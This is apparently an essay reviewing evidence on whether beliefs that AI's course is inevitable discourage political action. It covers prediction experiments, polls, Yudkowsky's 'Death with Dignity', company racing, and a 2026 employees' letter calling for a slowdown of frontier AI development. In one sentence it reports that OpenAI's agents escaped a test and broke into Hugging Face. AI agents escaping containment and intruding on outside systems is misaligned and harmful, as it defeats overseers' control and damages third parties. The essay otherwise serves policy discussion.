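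Those who gave up the dollar seem to have treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had foreseen. They reasoned that if they took only Box B, the AI would have expected that and the box would be full. Like Weber's Calvinists, they chose the act that seemed to go with the outcome they wanted, whereas people who accept the idle argument conclude from a fixed outcome that their act is pointless.

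Players' views on free will and determinism had no detectable connection with their choices, so a general belief in fate doesn't explain the result. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar. Predictions by human experts also had an effect. In a third experiment, 303 people considered imaginary situations such as a job interview. About 27 per cent made the equivalent choice when an AI had predicted it, 37 per cent when a human expert had, and 11 per cent when nobody had.

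In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds against an AI that always made the same prediction, and they learned the result after each round. When the AI always predicted "both", more and more players took both boxes. Across the experiment, the AI's accuracy rose from about 51 to 59 per cent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of the effect has a simpler explanation, because Box B was always empty for players who faced the "both" prediction, and finding it empty several times in a row gave them a good reason to take the dollar instead.

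The experiments matter here because some claims about AI's future, such as "People will never agree to slow this down," are also predictions about what the listener will do. If listeners think the source predicts people well, some may do what they think it has predicted. Naito and Shirado raise the possibility that AI predictions could support or undermine cooperation in this way, but their players acted alone and for a few dollars. The experiments also did not concern AI's arrival, its harms or unification.

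### Three speeches about AI and jobs

In the largest experiment on AI and political effort, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech by an invented politician, or no speech. The optimist promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimist predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speaker called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers.

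Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which made the optimistic, pessimistic and balanced cases. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who read each speech and people who read none.

| Speech | Change in the share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in the share willing to sign any petition |
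|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.6 lower | 3.0 lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 higher | 3.5 lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 higher | No detectable change |

The balanced speech made people want more intervention but less willing to sign anything asking for it. As in the climate tournament, a researcher who measured only opinions would have been wrong about people's willingness to act.

Nothing in the speeches encouraged resignation about AI. Battiston and colleagues' experiment concerns AI's benefits and harms, and it didn't vary whether AI's effects seemed inevitable. All three speakers said that the nation's response would define its character for generations, so everyone who read a speech was told that political choices matter. The clearest result resembles the apathy that comes from reassurance, because only the optimistic speech discouraged people from signing without making them want more intervention.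 The balanced speech's effect is harder to explain. Perhaps readers felt that their signatures weren't needed because a reasonable politician had promised to look after everything, although the pessimist made a promise too.

The loss of about 3 points came mainly from people who had no clear view beforehand of how AI would affect jobs. In the American sample, the loss was about 5 points for each of the two speeches. In Germany and Italy it was smaller and could have been due to chance, as could the differences between the countries. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the speeches' effects on policy views had disappeared. The effects of a single speech are evidently short-lived, but this is little evidence of what years of hearing the same message would do. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

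About 43 per cent of all participants said that they would sign a petition. At the end of the survey they could follow a link to the one they had chosen, and 320 people signed, just under 3 per cent of the sample and about one in fifteen of those who had said they would. The link took them out of the survey to a public website, and some may have disliked putting their names there or wanted to finish the survey.

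This makes the 3-point loss hard to interpret. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures on the website to the speeches people had read, so they know only that two speeches reduced the number who *said* they would sign. If the speeches reduced real signatures in the same proportion, about 7 per cent, a group of about 2,700 people would have lost about five of roughly 75 signatures. An experiment of this size could not have reliably detected that loss, even with perfect records.

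### Job losses and faith in democracy

In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. They first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. On average, respondents thought that AI destroys slightly more jobs than it creates. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives the average as 3.16 on a five-point scale with its midpoint at 3, from data collected in 2021. Those who saw AI as a destroyer of jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between people.

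A survey can't establish which came first, so the researchers also ran two experiments, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. According to ScienceBlog, half the participants considered a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and the other half considered one in which it creates more than it eliminates. The first half trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage politically with the development of AI. The researchers measured what people said they were willing to do, and the article's example of a reader who stops voting in local elections is the journalist's illustration.

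The belief studied is about a harm. The study also compared a gloomy future with a rosy one, so it is unclear whether the gloomy scenario reduced engagement or the rosy one raised it. A third group given no scenario would have settled this.

In Battiston's experiment, by contrast, readers of the pessimistic speech were nearly 4 points more willing to sign a petition than readers of the optimistic speech. The results may differ because the two teams asked about different acts, but also because they told people different things. Battiston's pessimist described a threat and offered to do something about it, and a petition was available. Granulo's participants considered a future in which the jobs had already gone. Someone asked to accept that might reasonably infer that elected governments had failed to prevent it, and think less of them. If so, a harm discourages people when it is presented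 as already done, but not when a politician proposes to stop it. Neither team tested this explanation.

In LMU Munich's press release *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future is "not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it. An experiment with this message would be a useful, direct test of an inevitability belief. His own experiments varied how many jobs AI would leave, not whether anyone could influence the number, so they don't show that his remedy would work.

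### Wanting control without expecting it

In polls, large majorities favour controlling AI. In Battiston's survey, 64 per cent of the people who had read no speech wanted politicians to intervene. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. About 64 per cent said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should ever build it, and only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. Superhuman AI is closer to unification than chatbots and industrial robots are, but a world could contain several superhuman systems. The institute has an interest in the result, although more neutral pollsters have found the same general direction of opinion.

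In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, nearly six in ten American adults were more worried that their government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. But about as many had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. More than half wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

Millions of people want AI to be kept under control but don't expect it to be. Fatalism may explain why they give both answers, but there can be other reasons.

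| Explanation | What the person thinks | What might change the person's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Nobody could control AI, even with everyone's support | A good reason to think that control is possible |
| Low salience | Control would be nice, but other problems come first, for voters and therefore for politicians | An event that makes AI urgent or personal |
| Distrust of government | The government could control AI, but it won't, or it will do it badly | Different people in office, or a law that officials visibly enforce |

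The evidence is strongest for low salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians' behaviour is consistent with this. Battiston and colleagues found that party manifestos and party leaders' Facebook posts in the three countries they studied hardly mentioned AI and automation. Their participants also knew little about the subject, and only 24 per cent could pick out the correct description of how systems such as ChatGPT work.

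Online searches provide a rough test of whether most people ignore AI regulation because they think it impossible. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when searches rose after newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The story gave parents a reason to care about regulation, but it contained nothing about whether regulation could work, so it gave people who thought it impossible no reason to reconsider. Searching takes a few seconds, however, and doesn't show that anyone did more.

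The same team asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages from a set of 18 on six themes and picked the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk, such as human extinction, did worst. Of the studies of attitudes to AI discussed here, this one comes closest to addressing fears about a single ruling AI.

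The method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether the best would persuade anyone or the worst would put people off. It also doesn't show why extinction came last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect such a danger with their own lives. People might equally find extinction unlikely, or think that a petition couldn't prevent it, which would be fatalism. Most of the team work for organisations that want the public to demand AI policy, and they overstate the success of some earlier campaigns. They name *The Day After* among the films that mobilized the public, although the studies Fiske reviewed found little sign of that.

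Low salience can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for people's low opinion of the institutions in charge. Pew's figures on government show this low opinion, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42 per cent of people in the five countries thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33 per cent who thought they did. Their respondents also saw technological change as something that happens to them. Distrust can lead to fatalism. Someone who thinks that only governments could restrain AI companies, and that the companies have bought the governments, will say that nothing can be done. This differs from thinking that technology follows its own course regardless of governments, because people can in principle remove the cause of the problem by electing someone else or limiting political donations.

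Salience and distrust can also change quickly if a party takes up the issue. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians for *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, and argue that this depends on whom the public believes AI will enrich or harm. These beliefs also seem to have mattered in the census experiments.

None of these polls included a question about whether anyone *could* control AI if enough people wanted to, which would identify fatalists. Without that question, the gap between wanting control and expecting it gives only an upper limit on how common fatalism might be, and the true figure is probably far lower. The gap in Battiston's survey between saying one would sign a petition and signing it has the same weakness. Many people who promise to sign petitions on other subjects don't sign them either, and the survey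 included no such petition for comparison.

Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups point to another group that polls would miss. Participants cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected the danger with politics. They often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position, much as the survivalists of the 1980s prepared for disaster on their own.

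## What people who call AI's course inevitable have done

People often don't do what they tell pollsters they would do, so their public actions are a useful check on polls. Few if any public figures hold the strict belief that AI unification is inevitable. Those who come closest have said that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, that it will arrive no matter who objects, or that somebody will build a dominant system and it should be their own side.

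### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, announced a new strategy for the institute called "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but he meant the argument seriously. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend, and so would not survive. He also thought restraint by a few companies would be useless. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he wrote, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

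Yudkowsky proposed that readers judge their work by how much it improved the odds of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A project that doubles the odds from 1:1 raises the chance of survival from 50 to 67 per cent, while one that doubles them from 1:99 raises it from 1 to about 2 per cent. Both earn the same credit on his scale, although the first saves about 17 times as many expected lives. The scale is meant to keep people working when they can no longer see their effect on the probability.

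His own effort followed the chance of survival more than the scale. He said he had fought hardest when that chance seemed around 50 per cent, and that he was now taking some time off and "trying a little less hard". Few people have said so plainly that they cut their effort because they thought they could no longer change the result. But he also said he had partly burned himself out, so exhaustion may explain some of the cut.

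Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He was willing to assume that humanity was very likely doomed and that the right aim was to maximise the odds of survival, but he found the "dignity" framing "demotivating and depressing". He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from card games, where a losing player works out which cards could still save the game and plays as if one of them will come.

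Readers who commented on the original post reacted to it differently. One said its attitude amounted to giving up and doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity as for survival. Another said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. A third found the thought of dying soon more motivating than the money they could earn elsewhere. Readers who quietly lost heart would have been less likely to comment.

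MIRI had been pessimistic for some time. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. Its newsletter stopped in July 2022, three months after Yudkowsky's post, and resumed in April 2024. The pause could reflect discouragement or other priorities.

Yudkowsky became more active in public. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. According to a *Transcript*, the hosts of the Bankless podcast asked him that year about a line they attributed to a MIRI executive, "We've given up hope, but not the fight". In early 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. It explained that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier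 development for a very long time (MIRI, 2024). In November 2025 its governance researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. The agreement would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and track the chips it needs.

MIRI redirected its effort, but in the opposite direction from the one that the model of prevention and shaping predicts for people certain of unification. It had spent years trying to shape superintelligence, lost faith in that, and turned to preventing it. It could do this because it was never certain that AI was unstoppable. It had concluded that its own technical research would fail, and later that a treaty might succeed. If it had been as pessimistic about treaties, it would have had little left to do. Its estimate of the danger rose,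 if anything, between 2022 and 2024, so a new belief about what might work better explains the growth in its campaigning.

### "It had better be us"

Racing is a common response among people who run AI companies and governments. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay defending American export controls on AI chips. He wrote that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the world would be unipolar for at least a while, with only the United States and its allies having the most capable models. He thought a temporary lead might last, because AI can help build better AI. Vice-President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris the next month that the AI future would be "won by building", not by hand-wringing about safety. In July the White House called its national AI plan *Winning the Race*.

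Such statements are closer to James Burnham's argument for an American empire than to fatalism, because the speakers assume that there will be a contest but not that any particular side will win. Amodei was also unsure that a unipolar world would last. None of them needed to believe that AI unification was inevitable, since a race makes sense to anyone who thinks that rivals will not stop and that coming second would be dangerous.

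The same people can race to build AI and call for restraint. Willison, a software developer who follows the industry closely, reported on his blog that in July 2026 Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's. Within days Amodei also signed a public request for tools to slow AI development. This is not necessarily hypocritical. Someone who fears losing a race has a good reason to want an agreement that binds every competitor. They also have a bad reason, since an agreement signed by the leader may lock in the leader's advantage. Either motive would lead someone to sign, so the signature doesn't show which one they had.

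### Inevitability as a strategy for power

Some critics think that the talk of inevitability is itself a way of taking control. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay that the magazine Noema published in December 2025, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". James O'Sullivan lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork. He argues that it works roughly as follows:

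1. Executives say that superhuman AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that it could be catastrophic.
2. They present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it first.
3. Investors, researchers and governments act on the forecast, so money and talent flow to a few companies and other kinds of AI go short.
4. The companies' growth then looks like proof of the forecast.
5. Citizens conclude that they can't influence technology and must leave it to engineers, a state he calls learned helplessness.

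He thinks that when executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean that nobody can stop them. He also claims that the debate about future machines distracts from present harms, such as software that sets the pace of warehouse work. He argues that the usual forecast of human-level AI in five to twenty years suits this purpose because it is near enough to justify investment and far enough away to put off accountability.

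The third and fourth steps describe an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy and don't require anyone to be insincere. The claim about strategy is harder to establish. O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, when Microsoft and most of the staff backed him against the board. That episode is good evidence that investors had more power than the directors, but Altman could have won even if nobody had believed that AI was inevitable. O'Sullivan also gives no case of an official dropping a rule because someone had persuaded her that AI could not be stopped.

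O'Sullivan's case that talk of inevitability is mainly a sales technique would be stronger if internal messages showed executives doubting in private what they call certain in public. It would also help if claims of inevitability became more common when a legislature took up a bill and faded when the bill died, or if legislators' notes recorded the claim as their reason for giving way. One would also expect to hear a sales technique mostly from people with something to sell. But O'Sullivan names Yudkowsky's circle among those who developed the idea of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's institute wants governments to ban superintelligence.

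The argument that AI companies benefit from forecasting a future that never arrives has also lost some force. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote in July 2026 that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. Forecasts that near can soon be checked, and they leave the companies very little time to put off accountability.

### People who work against a single ruler

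Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued for working on AI-enabled power concentration in an article for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs, a small group might hold power without needing anyone's consent. Hadshar found very few people working full time on this danger. She considered objections, including that preventing such concentration may be too hard and that attempts may backfire, but still recommended the work.

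Fatalism could explain why so few people work in the field, but there are more ordinary explanations. The problem had only recently been named, and few organisations were hiring. Many people who worry about concentrated power also already work on antitrust law, election rules or press freedom without calling it AI policy, so a count of specialists would miss them.

People with no theory about superintelligence have had some success in stopping parts of the AI industry. Developers cancelled a record number of data-centre projects in early 2026, while residents in many places were organising against them. Residents usually object to electricity bills, water use, noise or the loss of farmland. They are opposing a particular company's request for a permit, which the local council can refuse. Like the antinuclear activists Susan Fiske described, they can see an action that would work if enough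 people joined in.

A cancelled project may move to another county, which is the replacement argument on a small scale. Local refusals slow the whole industry only if there are enough of them to create a shortage of sites or power. Protesters can block a project without believing that AI as a whole can be stopped, so the cancellations aren't evidence that they believe it.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it. Signing takes little effort, but people convinced that nothing could be done would have had no obvious reason to sign.

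### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. The Decoder pointed out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

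The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. He also passed on a rough estimate, based on company headcounts from LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff, or 4 per cent of the three together. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory.

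An earlier letter is a poor baseline. The Hill reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to let staff criticise them openly, and six withheld their names. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed in 2026 were therefore mostly agreeing with their employers, while the 2024 signers were complaining about theirs, so the number of signers can't measure how many people had overcome a belief that AI was unstoppable.

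Mowshowitz admired the wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. Soares, still working at MIRI, thought this made the statement far too soft. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him on the substance but thought many people would not have signed a statement that said "stop".

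### Had "it cannot be stopped" been holding them back?

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers and the public comments in which 70 of them explained why they signed. None of them wrote that they had previously stayed silent because they thought nobody could stop AI. Several had revised their estimate of the danger, and described AI as moving faster than they had expected. Matthew Rahtz of Google called the recent pace a shock even after three years of testing AI capabilities, and Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said things were moving much faster than he had expected a year before.

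The obstacle signers mentioned most often was that nobody could slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does". People can believe this and still think everyone could slow down together, and both men signed because they wanted the means to do so.

A few people came closer to saying that their fatalism had lifted. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who opposes stopping AI and hopes for a future shared by many superintelligences, said the letter was the first thing to give her hope that coordination was possible. Mowshowitz quotes someone called Nick, who used to think slowing down was pointless, "like slightly delaying a roller coaster". He changed his mind because AI agents had begun to speed up the best safety researchers he knew, so he thought six extra months might now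 decide the outcome. He had doubted that a delay would help much, but apparently not that one was possible.

The letter could also have changed what people expected of others without making anyone less fatalistic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge, in which everyone knows that everyone else knows something. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at laboratories in both China and the United States see that the others also want to slow down. Both arguments rely on the mechanism in the example of 100 people who each join only if they expect enough others to join.

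Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what the companies stand to gain. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that slows down alone scores 0. If a company that races alone scores 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so learning that the other would like to slow down doesn't change its choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma Axios had in mind. But if racing alone scores only 2, perhaps because the winner would also suffer from losing control of its AI, each company prefers to slow down if it expects the other to, so a credible signal could be enough.

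Some signers thought they were in the more hopeful situation. Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that the technology could easily do as much damage to its creators as to anyone else, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared an international race that no nation would win. People who expect the winner to control what it builds will disagree. An agreement that includes them needs inspection and penalties, which may be why the signers asked for tools rather than promises.

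Some signers also worried that the remedy could cause the concentration it was meant to avoid. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands, and he wanted to start early on mechanisms that don't let "one actor own the future". Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only publicly released models could lead to the most advanced systems being used privately by a few.

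The timing suggests another cause. Earlier that month OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some signers mentioned it. Government had also begun to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials found it had similar capabilities. People who thought no government could hold back an AI company had just seen one do so, though it had restricted releases and not research.

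### What governments and companies did next

On 4 September the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws told the companies in a letter that a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

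President Trump refused. The United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", he said later that month, and he vowed never to stifle AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. This is a statement of policy and does not imply that braking is impossible, since a promise not to stop AI would be unnecessary if it couldn't be stopped.

After Trump met China's president Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, and no court can enforce it. Neither step limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The employees had asked for an international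 effort to build the tools for slowing down, and the new dialogue is a forum where governments might discuss one.

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, and Lotz (2026) reported on it the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the most expensive stage of building one, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei asked for a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

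A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do. But he thinks that halting AI development would be hard to achieve and undesirable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He therefore treats powerful AI as more or less bound to come but its dangers as open to change, and in his recent proposals he tries to shape its course. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their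 job. The complaint is fair, because good choices could reduce the danger without being enough to prevent disaster.

How much Anthropic gave up is uncertain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training start. The blogger believes that the schedule really changed, because the company's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The blogger also notes that new products kept arriving on schedule. Anthropic had listed its shares only eleven days before the essay. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

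A six-week delay is small, but it undercuts the claim that competition makes any voluntary delay impossible. It is much weaker evidence that competitors would accept a delay long enough to matter. It is also little evidence of how belief affects behavior, because Amodei had never said that nothing could be done. An example of someone abandoning fatalism would have to be a person who had said that and then changed course.

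### Setting beliefs beside acts

Several explanations fit these people's conduct. Amodei may have delayed a training run because he feared an accident, because thieves might steal the model, or because caution appeals to customers and legislators. Yudkowsky may have eased off because he despaired or because he was tired. People who speak in public about AI's course also have unusual influence over it, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a teacher or a bus driver would behave.

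The table compares what five people said about the chance of changing AI's course with what they did, using their own statements.

| Person | What they said about changing AI's course | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022–23 | Survival is out of reach, and one company's restraint only delays the end | Said he was trying a little less hard, then campaigned for a worldwide halt |
| Danny Sawyer, Google, 2026 | Slowing AI deliberately will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good | Signed, so that any attempt would follow careful planning |
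| David Clyde, OpenAI, 2026 | Worried about the chances of negotiating a slowdown fast enough | Signed, to demonstrate broad agreement |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI, 2026 | A slowdown must bind competitors, and the United States should keep its edge | Signed |
| Amodei, 2026 | Risk depends on people's choices, but a halt is hard to achieve and undesirable | Signed, delayed a training run and kept releasing models |

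Sawyer and Clyde signed despite doubting that a slowdown would succeed, but signing took them only a few minutes. The table doesn't show whether a doubter would give up a salary. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose name is also on the July list, gave up more. NDTV reported that he resigned in September, before his shares in the company had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. A staff list would record only that he left, but his reasons make his departure look more like protest than withdrawal.

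Better records are available than anyone has yet compiled. American charities publish annual accounts, so a researcher could check whether MIRI's spending fell after 2022 and what it spent money on after 2024. Old staff pages show who moved from alignment research to policy and who left the field. Many people in this small community have written about AI online for a decade, so a researcher could find when someone began to call an outcome unstoppable, then look at their work, donations and signatures in the following year. The search should also cover colleagues who never said this, since everyone's effort may have changed after the release of ChatGPT or the attack on Hugging Face.

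The signers of the July list all faced the same request in the same week, so a researcher could compare them with colleagues on the same teams who didn't sign, and ask both groups whether they had thought a slowdown was possible. The survey would have to be confidential, because 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names.
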